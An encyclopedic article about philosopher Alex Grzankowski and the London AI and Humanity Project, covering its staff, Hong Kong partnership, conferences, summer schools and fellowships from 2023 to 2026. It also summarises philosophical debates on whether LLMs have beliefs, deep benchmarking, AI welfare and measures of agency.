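# Alex Grzankowski and the London AI and Humanity Project

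## The project, its director and its aims

The London AI and Humanity Project (LAIHP) studies how people interact with artificial intelligence (AI). The philosopher Alex Grzankowski directs the project, which is based at the Institute of Philosophy, part of the School of Advanced Study at the University of London. The project brings academics together with researchers from technology companies. It hosts visiting fellows, holds conferences, runs a yearly summer school with a partner in Hong Kong and publishes a glossary of AI concepts.

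Mapping the Arts and Humanities' *London AI and Humanity Project (LAIHP)* outlines the project's remit. It is an entry in a national register commissioned by two public bodies, Research England and the Arts and Humanities Research Council. The entry, last modified in July 2026, lists the project as active and places its work in the philosophy of AI, AI ethics and human-AI interaction. These fields overlap. A philosopher of AI might ask whether a chatbot believes what it writes. Whether people trust the chatbot because they assume it does is a question about human-AI interaction, and whether a company may encourage that trust is an ethical question.

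This aim is broad, and the entry contains no research programme or target by which an outsider could judge the project. Its output gives a better idea of its leanings. An archived index of its glossary, *A philosophically informed glossary of key concepts in AI*, lists 15 entries, most of them about the mind and its powers, such as reasoning, intention and consciousness. Only the entries on bias and moral responsibility are squarely about ethics. But the project also announced a conference on responsible AI for May 2025.

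The Institute began in 2005 with a private donation and matching funds. The HowTheLightGetsIn festival's profile, *Institute of Philosophy*, describes the Institute's general purpose as supporting philosophical research and bringing it to the widest possible audience, inside and outside British universities. The project fits that purpose well because it invites visitors and publishes a free-standing reference work.

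Much of the project's work concerns large language models (LLMs), the basis of chatbots such as ChatGPT. An LLM learns from a large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) explains that an LLM produces whole answers by repeating that step, each time sampling a token based on the prompt and the tokens it has already generated.

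Philosophers disagree about how much this description leaves out. In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) accept that engineers build and train LLMs to predict the next token, but deny that this is all LLMs do. A user who asks for a joke wants a joke, not just any next token, and they argue that the training objective alone doesn't explain how the system comes up with one.

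### Grzankowski's posts

Grzankowski has a first degree from Cornell and a doctorate from the University of Texas at Austin. He taught at Texas Tech University and Cambridge before moving to Birkbeck, University of London. Birkbeck's *Welcome to Alex Grzankowski!* announced his appointment as a lecturer from 1 September 2016. He later taught a course there on the philosophy of AI, subtitled "Minds, Machines and Meaning".

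By the time *Thought: Its Origin and Reach*, a volume he edited with Anthony Savile, came out in 2024, Grzankowski was a reader (a senior British rank, below professor) and Associate Director of the Institute, according to the author biography carried by the bookseller Abbey's. It is less clear when he became director of the project, but a biography for a talk in February 2025 lists him as reader at Birkbeck, Associate Director of the Institute and director of the project.

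In June 2025 Daily Nous, a news site for philosophers, reported in *Grzankowski from Birkbeck to King's* that Grzankowski had accepted a post as Senior Lecturer in Mind and Metaphysics at King's College London. Leiter Reports' *Grzankowski from Birkbeck to KCL* gave the starting date as 1 September and included a note from him about the department he was leaving. He wrote that Birkbeck philosophy had once had 13 staff and now had four full-time members and two part-time ones, a contraction he called "devastating". He did not name the cuts as his reason for leaving, and he expected Birkbeck to replace him with a permanent lecturer.

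The move changed his main employer but not his role in the project. Daily Nous reported that he would stay at the Institute part-time to lead the project. His King's College London staff page, *Alex Grzankowski*, still lists him as Associate Director of the Institute and Director of the project, and PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, lists his post at the School of Advanced Study as part-time.

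### From intentionality to AI

Grzankowski's research centres on representation in the philosophy of mind and language, according to *Alex Grzankowski*, his staff profile at his former college, Birkbeck. Thoughts are about things. Indiana Jones fears snakes, and a child can hate the monster under the bed although there is no monster. Philosophers call this intentionality, and many explain it by supposing that minds contain representations, states that stand for things. Analytic philosophers have mostly studied attitudes to propositions, such as the belief that it is raining, which is true or false depending on the weather. In papers from 2013 onwards, and in a 2018 volume he edited with Michelle Montague, Grzankowski examined attitudes that seem to lack this form, such as fearing snakes, which does not seem to be a matter of believing or wanting that something is the case. He has also written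 on whether emotions represent values, and on whether a belief could still be the same belief if it represented something else.

In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) consider whether chatbots have beliefs, using the philosopher Jerry Fodor's representational account. On this account, believing something means having an internal state that has that thing as its content and plays the causal role people ordinarily expect of a belief. A chatbot's sentence about Paris is therefore only indirect evidence that it believes anything about Paris. One would want to know whether some state inside the network stands for Paris, and whether that state shapes what the system goes on to write. The account does not mention felt experience, so a system could meet it without being conscious. Without insisting that Fodor was right, Grzankowski and colleagues claim that if an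 LLM meets the terms of a plausible account like this one, people may credit it with beliefs in that sense, so long as they are clear about the sense they mean.

Representation also matters in practice. In his glossary entry on the term, Grzankowski asks whether an AI system considered a person's gender or race when reaching an output. A system that never receives an applicant's gender as an input may still form an internal state that tracks it, so answering the question requires examining what the system represents as well as its inputs.

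Grzankowski's concern with what goes on inside a system also shapes his view of how to test one. In "Real Sparks of Artificial Intelligence and the Importance of Inner Interpretability", he objected to Microsoft researchers judging GPT from the outside and recommended work that uncovers its internal activity. He also argued that benchmarks, the fixed sets of tests used to measure and compare AI systems, often fail to separate intelligence from good mimicry. That argument appears in *Benchmarking Intelligence Better* (Grzankowski 2025), the abstract for a talk advertised at Oxford for 5 February 2025.

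The worry draws on two thought experiments. Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a reply for every possible turn of a conversation and looks up the right one. Its conversation would be faultless, yet few people would call it intelligent. John Searle imagined a person in a room who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without understanding any of the language. In both cases the performance is good, and the problem is how it is produced. Grzankowski therefore proposed "deep benchmarking", which means finding the mechanism by which a system does a task, then working out whether a mechanism of that kind amounts to intelligent activity.

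In early 2025, Grzankowski thought that LLMs plausibly contained mechanisms behind some intelligent activities, but that those activities were "a good way off" from understanding meaning, let alone from human-level general intelligence. Models have improved a great deal since, but his argument is about mechanisms, so higher scores alone would not change his view much. Evidence about how newer models work internally might change it more.

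### Colleagues and project partners

Benjamin Henke sent the call for the project's 2025 visiting fellows to a philosophy mailing list (Henke 2025, *VISITING FELLOWSHIP*) and is the contact for the same call on PhilJobs, where it was advertised as *Senior or Junior AI Fellow*. Henke also wrote the glossary's entry on consciousness and co-wrote the one on benchmarks with Grzankowski. The AI & Humanity Lab, the project's partner in Hong Kong, lists Grzankowski, Henke and Barry Smith under the Institute in its report on the 2025 summer school. This is the London philosopher Barry C. Smith, not the Barry Smith who works on ontology at Buffalo.

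Emma Borg is a Professor at the Institute. The government biography *Professor Emma Borg* lists her specialisms as the philosophy of mind and language, cognitive science and business ethics. According to her own site, she took up the post in January 2024 after more than 25 years at the University of Reading. Her 2024 book *Acting for Reasons* defends common-sense psychology, the everyday practice of explaining people's actions by their beliefs and desires. One question in the glossary is whether that practice extends to chatbots. Borg wrote the glossary's entries on rationality and on chatbots and meaning.

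The project also has outside collaborators, whom it calls project partners, including Murray Shanahan, Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street. PhilEvents' *Philosophy of AI Conference 2026* (2026), a notice for an Institute conference, lists Shanahan's affiliation as DeepMind, Google's AI research company. Keeling and Street's 2025 paper with Grzankowski lists them as members of Google's Paradigms of Intelligence team. The project describes itself as joining academia and industry, and at least among these three partners, industry largely means Google. The 2025 fellowship call also promised fellows a "Google Day", a lunch and symposium with researchers from Google and Google DeepMind, although it mentioned a social event for people from technology companies in general too.

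Grzankowski and the project's partners do not always agree. He and his colleagues reject the view that LLMs just predict tokens, and they took their clear statement of that view from Shanahan.

### The Hong Kong lab

The AI & Humanity Lab at the University of Hong Kong is the project's closest institutional ally and co-organises its summer schools. *Philosophy of AI*, a page on the philosopher Herman Cappelen's personal site, describes him as the lab's founder and director. The lab's interdisciplinary projects start from philosophy and study how AI interacts with and changes humanity. Its principal investigators include philosophers of language and of AI safety, a law professor who works on intellectual property, and a musicologist who studies AI in songwriting.

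The University of Hong Kong faculty's account of its *AI&Humanity Lab* presents the most pressing challenges of AI as fundamentally philosophical and only secondarily technical. This is a stronger claim than any in the London project's entry in the register.

The AI & Humanity Lab's *People* page lists the London project as one of two external affiliates. The other is the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI. The London project belongs to the University of London and is not a branch of the lab.

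The two directors also seem to differ on how much of a mind LLMs have. Cappelen and Josh Dever's book *Going Whole Hog* defends AI cognition. Grzankowski and colleagues cite it as a rare across-the-board defence, though one that stays neutral on consciousness. Grzankowski judges mental capacities more case by case. He is willing to attribute beliefs to LLMs under certain conditions, but in early 2025 he still did not attribute understanding to them.

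### Money and dates

According to Cappelen, the Hong Kong lab is funded by a major grant from the University of Hong Kong. The register, the lab's pages and the fellowship notices do not give the London project's funding source, its founding date or a formal division of roles among its staff.

The sources appear to conflict on whether the project provides funding. The register's entry on this reads "No, this infrastructure does not provide funding." Yet the 2025 fellowship call offered "a limited number of bursaries" towards travel and accommodation, and places for three fellows in a shared apartment. Both may be accurate, since the entry probably refers to research grants, which are much larger than help with a visitor's rent. The practice may also have changed, as the entry dates from more than a year after the call.

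The project was probably running by 2024. An early call for summer school applications on the AI & Humanity Lab site lists it as an organiser, alongside the Institute. The first school seems to have taken place in 2024, since the lab later wrote that the series spent its first two years in Paris before moving to Venice in 2026.

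## The first conference and summer school, 2023 to 2024

The Institute and the Hong Kong lab were working together a year before the first summer school. On 31 May and 1 June 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, they held a conference in London called "ChatGPT and Other Creative Rivals". The AI & Humanity Lab's *ChatGPT and other creative rivals* lists three topics: whether LLMs are intelligent and in what way, how to make sure people use them for good, and how they will change the world. The lab's *Chat GPT and Other Creative Rivals (Conference Video Now Online)* adds that speakers discussed whether an LLM can be an author.

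Both posts name the lab and the Institute as organisers and neither mentions Grzankowski or the London project, so it makes sense to treat the conference as an Institute event that preceded the project's documented programme. The collaboration with Hong Kong probably began around this time, since Cappelen also lists a talk on AI agency at the Institute in May 2023.

Nicholas Shadbolt, Rosa Cao, Anandi Hattiangadi, Murray Shanahan and Gary Marcus spoke on the first day. On the second day, Cappelen and his regular co-author Josh Dever gave a joint talk, and the other speakers were Ryan Born, Karen Lancaster, William Chan, Catherine Clark, Jackie Kay and David Papineau. The organisers wanted people from both universities and industry, and Shanahan worked in both. The biography with his *Talking About Large Language Models* (2023) lists him as a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind and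 a professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London.

Shanahan and Marcus had published sceptical views of LLMs in the months before the conference. Cappelen and Dever went there to argue that ChatGPT has beliefs.

### The sceptics

*Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022), the paper behind that summary, starts from the way people talk about machines, such as saying that a phone "thinks" it is in the car park. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this the intentional stance, which means making sense of a thing's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent. Shanahan doesn't mind it as shorthand, because nobody takes it literally. He worries more about chatbots, which converse well enough for people to forget that they are using shorthand.

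His main example compares two answers to the same question. Alice asks Bob, whom she has known for years, which country lies south of Rwanda, and he says Burundi. She then asks BOT, an imaginary chatbot built on an LLM, and gets the same answer. Bob knows that Alice is asking and wants to tell her something she doesn't know. If she doubts him, he can look it up or ask someone. BOT's software instead gives the LLM a hidden passage that introduces a dialogue between a user and a clever AI agent, includes sample questions and answers, and ends with Alice's question. The LLM then continues the passage with statistically likely text, which names Burundi.

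Shanahan asks whether BOT knows that Burundi is south of Rwanda, and considers the LLM and the chatbot separately. The LLM may "know" which words tend to follow which, but that isn't the same as knowing a fact about Africa. It can predict equally well that "little" follows "twinkle, twinkle", where there is no fact to know. The chatbot as a whole is at least the sort of thing that could have beliefs. Shanahan thinks a simple one has none, because beliefs about the world require an ability to revise them in the light of evidence from the world, and BOT can't gather that evidence.

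One objection is that training may have produced more than word statistics, because the best way to predict text may be to develop internal mechanisms that amount to knowledge or belief. Shanahan accepts that LLMs develop surprising abilities and that they contain knowledge in the sense that an encyclopedia does. But he replies that nothing inside an LLM can be sensitive to truth, since it has nothing outside itself to check its words against. This reply is open to question, because most people's beliefs about Burundi also come from reading, and few people have checked them. Shanahan would presumably answer that people could check, and that they learned to speak by dealing with others in a shared world.

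His conclusion covers only simple chatbots. He considered giving one access to Wikipedia, showing it pictures or having it control a robot, and he thought some of these additions would make it less strained to describe the system as having beliefs. He still advised caution, because a system that correctly labels a photograph "dog" may be responding to a kennel in the picture rather than to the dog. He said he wasn't claiming that LLM-based systems could never have beliefs.

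Shanahan found it harder to settle whether LLMs reason than whether they have beliefs. The validity of a logical inference doesn't depend on its subject matter, so an LLM's lack of contact with the world doesn't rule out reasoning. He worried instead about whether its reasoning could be trusted, because an LLM imitates well-formed arguments, whereas a theorem prover follows the rules of logic by design. The models of early 2023 also made occasional mistakes. Models have since become much more reliable, but Shanahan also thought that nobody could fully trust an LLM's reasoning without reverse-engineering the model to find out how it reached its answers, which is close to Grzankowski's interest in inner mechanisms.

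Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the technology, was blunter. In a 2022 Undark interview, *Why Mastering Language Is So Difficult for AI*, he said people think that GPT-3, an LLM released before ChatGPT, understands human language, "which it certainly does not". He called it an autocomplete system, like the one on a phone. That remark doesn't explain why a system that predicts words couldn't also understand them, whereas Shanahan at least named a condition that a future system might meet.

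### The case for belief

Cappelen and Dever called their talk "ChatGPT Has Beliefs: Methodology and Arguments". Their fullest statement of the case came two years later in *Going Whole Hog* (Cappelen and Dever 2025), which argues that ChatGPT is a "full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent", with desires and plans as well as beliefs.

Their argument has two premises. The first is that ChatGPT understands and answers questions. For example, when asked for the capital of France, it answers that it is Paris. The second is that having some mental capacities implies having others. Anything that reliably answers questions on a topic knows things about that topic, and anything that knows something also believes it. Answering a question is also an action, actions involve intentions, and intentions involve goals. Together, the premises imply that ChatGPT has knowledge, beliefs, intentions and goals.

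The "methodology" in the talk's title probably refers to where such an argument should begin. Shanahan begins with how the system works. Cappelen and Dever think it is a mistake to start there or with a favourite theory of mind. They point out that human brains are also opaque, yet people work out what others believe without examining neurons. They see no reason to hold chatbots to a different standard.

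The book quotes Marcus calling LLMs "little more than autocomplete on steroids" and treats the line as an example of a common fallacy. Michael Jordan is a basketball player, but it doesn't follow that he is *just* a basketball player. A more careful sceptic might add that text prediction fully explains what LLMs do. Cappelen and Dever then ask whether "what LLMs do" includes understanding questions. If it does, the sceptic has conceded that LLMs understand, and if it doesn't, the sceptic has assumed that they don't. The sceptic could avoid both problems by describing the behaviour neutrally, as the production of certain words in response to others, and arguing that the best explanation of it doesn't mention understanding. As Cappelen and Dever say, that would take real work.

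The charge of fallacy is weaker against Shanahan because he gives a separate reason for doubt, which is that a simple chatbot can't check its words against the world. Cappelen and Dever do discuss that kind of objection. They consider eight things that critics say ChatGPT lacks, including a body that shares our world. Under that heading they discuss whether it lacks the ability to update its beliefs in light of evidence, which is almost Shanahan's wording.

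The argument depends mostly on its first premise. If "ChatGPT answered my question" is a plain observation, Cappelen and Dever need little more to reach their conclusion, but if it is shorthand, like the remark about the phone, their argument fails. Shanahan expects careful speakers to retract such remarks when pressed. A user might say that a robot knew there was a cup nearby, but an engineer might hesitate to say that it really understood the situation. Cappelen and Dever argue in one chapter that people who say such things about ChatGPT are neither speaking loosely nor pretending, and part of their case concerns whether speakers retract these remarks. Even if they are right about what people mean, people could still be mistaken about the chatbot, so they also need to defend observation as a source of evidence, which they do in a separate chapter.

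The two sides also differ over what chatbots write about themselves. Chatbots often write that they enjoy answering questions and want to help. Cappelen and Dever (2023), in *Should We Trust (or care about) what ChatGPT Tells us About Itself*, the abstract for a talk that November, argue that such reports can be vital to theories about LLMs, much as people's reports are to theories about people. Shanahan has been warier. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024), which he co-wrote, finds little argument or evidence for taking seriously a chatbot's claims to be conscious, but adds that LLMs are surely more than "stochastic parrots", a dismissive name for systems that stitch together phrases from their training data.

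### After the conference

Cappelen and Dever first claimed that ChatGPT has beliefs and now claim that it has nearly a whole mind, while Marcus still criticises LLMs. Shanahan has distanced himself from the strongest reading of his paper. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (Shanahan 2024), he wrote that he had never meant that LLMs are just next-token predictors in any deep metaphysical sense, and he cited Grzankowski's paper with Downes and Forber on that view. He had been asking when the word "belief" is appropriate, and he wrote that it becomes more appropriate as systems gain the ability to see, retrieve web pages, run code and act through a body. Many current chatbots can do all of these except the last, so by this measure they are well ahead of BOT. The note lists him at the Institute, which had hosted him as a speaker 18 months earlier.

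Hattiangadi is more sceptical than Shanahan. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that an LLM's words would have literal meaning only if the LLM had intentions of a certain kind, and that it can't plausibly have them. Cappelen and Dever rely on nearly the same connection between meaning and intention, but they start from the claim that ChatGPT answers questions and infer that it has intentions. Both sides can accept that meaningful speech requires intentions, in which case they disagree about whether it is more certain that LLMs lack intentions or that they answer questions. Despite this disagreement, Hattiangadi and Schoubye wrote the paper for a volume that Cappelen is editing with Rachel Sterken, a colleague in Hong Kong.

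*Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) agrees with Cappelen and Dever that traditional philosophy of language builds in assumptions about human speakers, but finds that their book leaves some questions unexplored.

### The 2024 summer school

The London project was a named organiser of the first Philosophy of AI Summer School, alongside the Institute and Hong Kong's AI & Humanity Lab. PhilEvents' *Philosophy of AI Summer School* and the lab's call for applications, *Philosophy of AI summer school*, both give the dates as 1 to 5 July 2024 and the location as the University of London's Paris campus.

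The school was mainly for doctoral students, postdocs and other early-career researchers in philosophy. People in neighbouring fields could also apply, and the organisers would consider master's students and professionals. Applications closed on 1 February. Each student would bring a poster on their own research and receive a certificate. The fee was £440, so 40 students paying in full would have brought in £17,600.

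The organisers divided those 40 places equally between two tracks. One covered the ethics, politics and social implications of AI, and its announced lecturers were Boris Babic and Brian Wong from the University of Hong Kong, Rachel Rudolph from Auburn University and Kate Vredenburgh from the London School of Economics. The other covered philosophy of mind and language, metaphysics and epistemology (the theory of knowledge) as they relate to AI. Grzankowski was to teach on this track with Hattiangadi, Sterken and Barry Smith, the Institute's director. Students could attend sessions on either track, though the organisers wanted a balance of interests.

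This design shows the project's scope more clearly than its entry in the national register does. The ethics of AI had as many places and announced lecturers as the philosophy of mind and language, so it was half of the teaching. But both lecturers from the Institute were on the mind and language track, while two of the three from Hong Kong were on the ethics track. The London side seems to have relied on its partner and on outside lecturers for ethics, which fits the small share of ethics entries in its glossary.

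The mind and language track also continued the argument from the 2023 conference. Hattiangadi had spoken there, as had Cappelen, who was due to give one of the school's evening keynotes. In *Large Language Models*, the abstract for an Oxford seminar that October, Smith (2024) asked the related question of whether people should treat chatbots as agents or as tools. He thought the answer depended on whether chatbots really use and understand a language.

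The other announced keynote speakers were Joanna Bryson of the Hertie School, Raphaël Millière of Macquarie University, Laurie Paul of Yale and Nicholas Shea of the University of London. All 13 people on the announced programme had university posts, although the organisers of the 2023 conference had deliberately included industry. Any company researchers who taught at the school would have joined after this announcement.

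The announcement names Grzankowski as a lecturer but doesn't say who did the organising within each institution. On 24 December 2024, he announced "Philosophy of AI Summer School 2" in *Save the Data*, a message to a philosophy mailing list (Grzankowski 2024). It was planned for the following summer, again in Paris and with the same three organisers. The "2" in the name is a further sign that the first school went ahead.

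## Seminars, visiting fellows and summer schools, 2025 to 2026

The project's programme for early 2025 included a seminar series called AI Affect, named after the psychologists' word for feelings and moods. Its five speakers were Amanda McCroskery, Jeff Sebo, Tom Everitt, Rob Long and Tim Salomons. Long spoke on taking AI welfare seriously, and Everitt on agency as backwards causality. These subjects are connected because one argument for AI welfare depends on whether AI systems are agents.

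### The case for AI welfare

Long works at Eleos AI, a nonprofit that studies AI welfare, and Sebo works at New York University. Long, Sebo and colleagues (2024) argue in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will matter morally by around 2035. They call something a moral patient if it matters morally for its own sake, and a welfare subject if it also has interests, so that things can go better or worse for it.

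They reach this conclusion by two routes. The first goes through consciousness, by which they mean subjective experience, and depends on three claims: consciousness is enough to make something a moral patient, certain computational features are enough for consciousness, and some AI systems will soon have those features. Scientific theories of consciousness suggest several candidates for these features, including a global workspace, which makes information in one part of a system available to the rest, and an attention schema, which is a system's model of its own attention.

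The second route has the same structure but replaces consciousness with "robust agency", the ability to set and pursue goals. The argument is that a life plausibly goes better when desires are satisfied, whether or not anyone feels the satisfaction. Some philosophers think people can be harmed after death for this reason. Long and colleagues cited systems such as Voyager as evidence that AI was heading towards robust agency. Voyager played the video game Minecraft by setting its own goals, writing code to achieve them and storing the skills it acquired.

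They claimed only that such systems had some key properties of robust agency, and noted that the systems of 2024 were unreliable. AI agents have improved a great deal since, which strengthens the technical half of this route but not the moral half. Agents' improved planning gives no reason to abandon the view that unfelt desires don't matter.

Each route also works only if all of its claims are true. Suppose someone gives each of the three claims a 30% chance and treats them as independent. The chance that all three are true is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 3%, and a second independent route with the same odds would raise the chance that at least one route succeeds to about 5%. Long and colleagues don't offer figures like these. Whether 5% is a realistic possibility in their sense depends on what is at stake and how burdensome the precautions are, and the precautions they ask for are mostly light.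 They want AI companies to acknowledge that the issue is serious and train their chatbots to do the same, to assess their systems for signs of consciousness and agency, and to prepare policies for treating them appropriately.

Long and colleagues think that it often makes sense to treat animals as moral patients until someone shows otherwise, because wrongly denying that an animal matters is usually the much worse mistake. With AI, they think that wrongly denying that a system matters and wrongly treating it as if it does could both be grave mistakes. A company can run many copies of a trained model, so neglecting its interests could do harm on an enormous scale. Wrongly granting it interests could divert resources from people and animals who need them, or lead governments to give AI systems legal and political rights that the systems could use against humans. The three steps don't settle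 how to weigh these risks, and Long and colleagues deliberately take no position on what people would owe to AI systems that did matter.

### Agency as backwards causality

Everitt, a researcher at DeepMind, has worked on how to tell whether something is an agent. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which he co-wrote, defines agents roughly as systems that would change their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. For example, a firm that sets a price to maximise profit would set a different one if its customers became more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider.

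Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but there is ice, so it moves the way it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese if it moves right and the cheese is there (0.75 × 0.9), or if it slips left and the cheese is there instead (0.25 × 0.1). It therefore has a 70% chance of getting the cheese if it chooses right and a 30% chance if it chooses left.

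Now suppose an experimenter swaps the odds, so that the cheese is on the left nine times in ten. A mouse that learns about the change over repeated trials will start going left, whereas a clockwork mouse built to roll right will keep rolling right. Both behaved identically before the change, so watching them then would not have revealed which was the agent.

The causality is "backwards" because the usual position of the cheese explains the mouse's choice, through what the mouse learned on earlier trials, even though the mouse chooses before it reaches the cheese. Kenton and colleagues represent this by adding a second set of variables to an ordinary causal diagram, one for the rule that governs each event. An arrow then runs from the rule for the cheese to the mouse's rule for choosing, although the choice happens first. Under suitable assumptions, their algorithm uses experiments to find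 such arrows, and from them works out which variables are decisions and what goals those decisions serve.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, including Everitt, describe the same feedback as "backwards causality" in a post on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research. They treat agency as a matter of degree along several dimensions, such as how quickly a system adapts and how consistently it pursues a goal. A human is more agentic than a fish, which is more agentic than a thermostat. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), MacDermott and Everitt later turned Dennett's intentional stance into a numerical measure that researchers can use whether they know a system's goal or have only a range of candidates.

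This work is difficult to apply to questions about welfare because it can count a training process as an agent, and it is hard to see how a training process could be a moral patient. If someone alters a heater so that it cools the room, for example, the thermostat won't adapt. But its designers would have built it differently had they known, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. They say much the same about most systems trained by reinforcement learning, which learn by trial and error from rewards. Such a system usually stops adapting when training ends, so they count the training process as the agent, not the finished system.

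LLMs may avoid this problem, because they can respond to new information in a prompt without further training. If a user tells an AI agent that a command now deletes files instead of copying them, and the agent stops using it, the agent has adapted by itself. MacDermott and colleagues think LLMs probably belong on the highest of Dennett's four levels of adaptation, with creatures that learn from others. But this is only evidence of goal-directedness. Robust agency, as Long and colleagues describe it, also involves something like beliefs and desires.

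### Grzankowski at Oxford

OxTalks, the University of Oxford's calendar of talks, listed Grzankowski as a speaker at two events in February 2025. On 5 February he was due to give "Benchmarking Intelligence Better" in a lunchtime series on ethics in AI, hosted by the philosophers Thomas Mitchell and David Storrs-Fox. On 13 February he was to join the Oxford professors Ruth Chang, Philipp Koralus and John Tasioulas for a colloquium called "Two Mistakes in AI Design?".

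The worry about mimicry from the first talk also applies to Everitt's approach. Everitt's test is more demanding than an ordinary benchmark because it changes the environment and checks whether the system adapts, but it is still a test of behaviour. Block's machine could also store suitable replies to news that the cheese had moved. MacDermott and colleagues partly anticipate this worry, since they promised a further result showing that a system must have a causal model of its environment to adapt. That result would connect the system's behaviour to what it represents internally. Grzankowski would presumably still want to find that model inside the system.

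### The visiting fellowships

The project invited fellows to the Institute for six weeks, from 19 May to 27 June 2025. The fellowships, advertised on PhilJobs, were open to academics and other researchers in the philosophy of AI or closely related fields, and the project hoped to choose a mix of senior and junior people. Applicants had until 23 February to send a CV, a writing sample and a short description of the work they wanted to present. The project planned to tell them the result on 4 March.

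Fellows would get a desk at the Institute, across the street from the British Museum, and might also get a bursary or a room in the shared apartment. The fellowship was part-time and centred on conversation, and the call didn't ask for a paper or report at the end. Every Tuesday and Thursday, a fellow or someone from the local AI community would give a lunchtime talk in a series called Turing Tables. The six weeks had room for 12 talks, though the first Tuesday clashed with a conference. Besides the Google Day, the project planned a social event for people from universities, policy organisations and technology companies.

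The project also encouraged fellows to apply to the Paris summer school, which began on the Monday after the fellowship ended. Someone who attended everything would have spent seven weeks with much the same group of people.

### The conference on responsible AI

The fellowship was to open with *Responsible AI*, a public conference at Senate House in London on 19 and 20 May 2025. The conference notice lists the project, the Institute of Philosophy and the Hong Kong lab as hosts and offers in-person and online tickets. The Institute's calendar names Grzankowski as the organiser, one of the few events for which a source does so.

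Rob Reich of Stanford, who works on ethics, technology and democracy, was to give the keynote. The other confirmed speakers were Julia Haas and Laura Weidinger of Google DeepMind, Nora Ni Loideain of the University of London, Rachel Sterken of the University of Hong Kong, James Kirkpatrick of Oxford, Kate Vredenburgh of the London School of Economics and Barry Smith. In January the project had also advertised a talk by Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind, but he was not on the list Henke sent out on 7 February.

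The announced theme was responsibility, ethics and governance as AI changes society, and the intended audience included policymakers and the general public. The event was broader than the 2023 conference, which focused more on what LLMs are. Smith was the only speaker from the Institute, so the London side again relied mostly on outside speakers for ethics.

### The second Paris school

The second summer school ran from 30 June to 4 July 2025 at the University of London's Paris campus. The AI & Humanity Lab's subsequent report, *Philosophy of AI Summer School 2025 Unites Global Scholars in Paris* (2025), describes lectures, workshops and poster sessions where participants discussed their own research. Topics included the ethics of AI, machine consciousness, explanation in cognitive systems and the future of human-AI interaction.

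The report lists 13 speakers and facilitators. Five came from the University of Hong Kong: Cappelen, Sterken, Boris Babic, Brian Wong and Haochen Sun. Grzankowski, Henke and Smith represented the Institute. The others were Reuben Adams of University College London, Ophelia Deroy of LMU Munich, Sarah Fisher of Cardiff, Henry Shevlin of Cambridge and Haas of Google DeepMind. The same 13 names appear in the AI & Humanity Lab's *Philosophy of AI Summer School 2025* (2025), posted a month earlier. Everyone may have attended as planned, or the lab may have reused its earlier list, so the report is better evidence that the school took place than that all 13 people taught.

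Six of the 13 had also been on the programme announced for 2024. Haas was the only one from a company, and the organisers had announced nobody from a company the year before. The fee was €600, and according to PhilEvents students had to find their own accommodation.

Only some notices for this school include the project's name. Grzankowski used it in his first notice, and the fellowship call referred to "the LAIHP AI Summer School". The later announcements and the report list only the Institute and the Hong Kong lab as hosts. Grzankowski and Henke both taught there under the Institute's name, so the difference probably reflects labelling more than who did the work.

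### Events in 2026

The Institute began 2026 with two free online sessions organised with the UK government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The first, on 27 January, was about whether AI assistants are tools or colleagues, which is close to the question Smith had raised at Oxford in 2024. In *AI Assistants*, the Institute of Philosophy and DSIT promised policymakers a clear way of thinking about these systems, including which parts of the technology are new and which are old ideas under new names. Smith chaired a panel of Henke, Deroy, Murray Shanahan and Nicholas Shea.

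Grzankowski, Emma Borg and Smith were to speak at the second session, on 10 February, with Shea as chair. The Institute of Philosophy and DSIT's *Responsible AI*, which shares its title with the 2025 conference, covered hallucination (when a chatbot makes things up), trust, bias and accountability. Its central claim was that responsible AI is a series of trade-offs, each distributing risks differently, rather than a single technical achievement. For example, if a company makes a chatbot decline to answer whenever it is unsure, fewer users will receive false answers, but more will go without a true answer they needed.

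The Institute planned a conference called "Reasoning and Agency in AI" for 21 and 22 May in London. The PhilEvents notice lists Paul Boghossian of New York University and Shanahan as keynote speakers. The other listed speakers were Shea, Adrian Alsmith and Oya Celikutan of King's College London, Leonard Dung of Bochum, Arianna Manzini of DeepMind and Zheng Zhang of the University of Hong Kong. An earlier version of the notice, which the Institute's manager emailed to a philosophy mailing list in December 2025, named Demetra Brady of DeepMind instead of Manzini and did not include Zhang.

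The third summer school had the same theme as the conference. The notice for the Institute of Philosophy's *Philosophy of AI Summer School 2026* lists it for 15 to 19 June at Venice International University, with one lighter afternoon so that students could visit the city's art Biennale. LMU Munich joined the Institute and the University of Hong Kong as a host. LMU already had links with both, since Deroy had taught in Paris and the LMU philosopher Christian List gave two talks at the Hong Kong lab in March 2026, one on whether artificial agents can have free will. The organisers now explicitly welcomed people from industry as students.

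The school probably took place, but the evidence is indirect. The AI & Humanity Lab had opened registration and reported that the two Paris schools had received "great feedback". VedphLab's *AI and Universities*, a notice from Ca' Foscari University in Venice, also advertised a talk by Cappelen on 17 June, the Wednesday of the school's week, so he may well have been in the city to teach. The school's announcement doesn't name the instructors, but it lists speakers from the University of Hong Kong, the University of London and King's. The speaker from King's could be Grzankowski.

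It is safer to credit the 2026 events to the Institute, because none of these notices from that year mentions the London AI and Humanity Project. The national register still listed the project as active that July, though, and its director and Henke took part in the sessions with the government.

### Academics and company researchers

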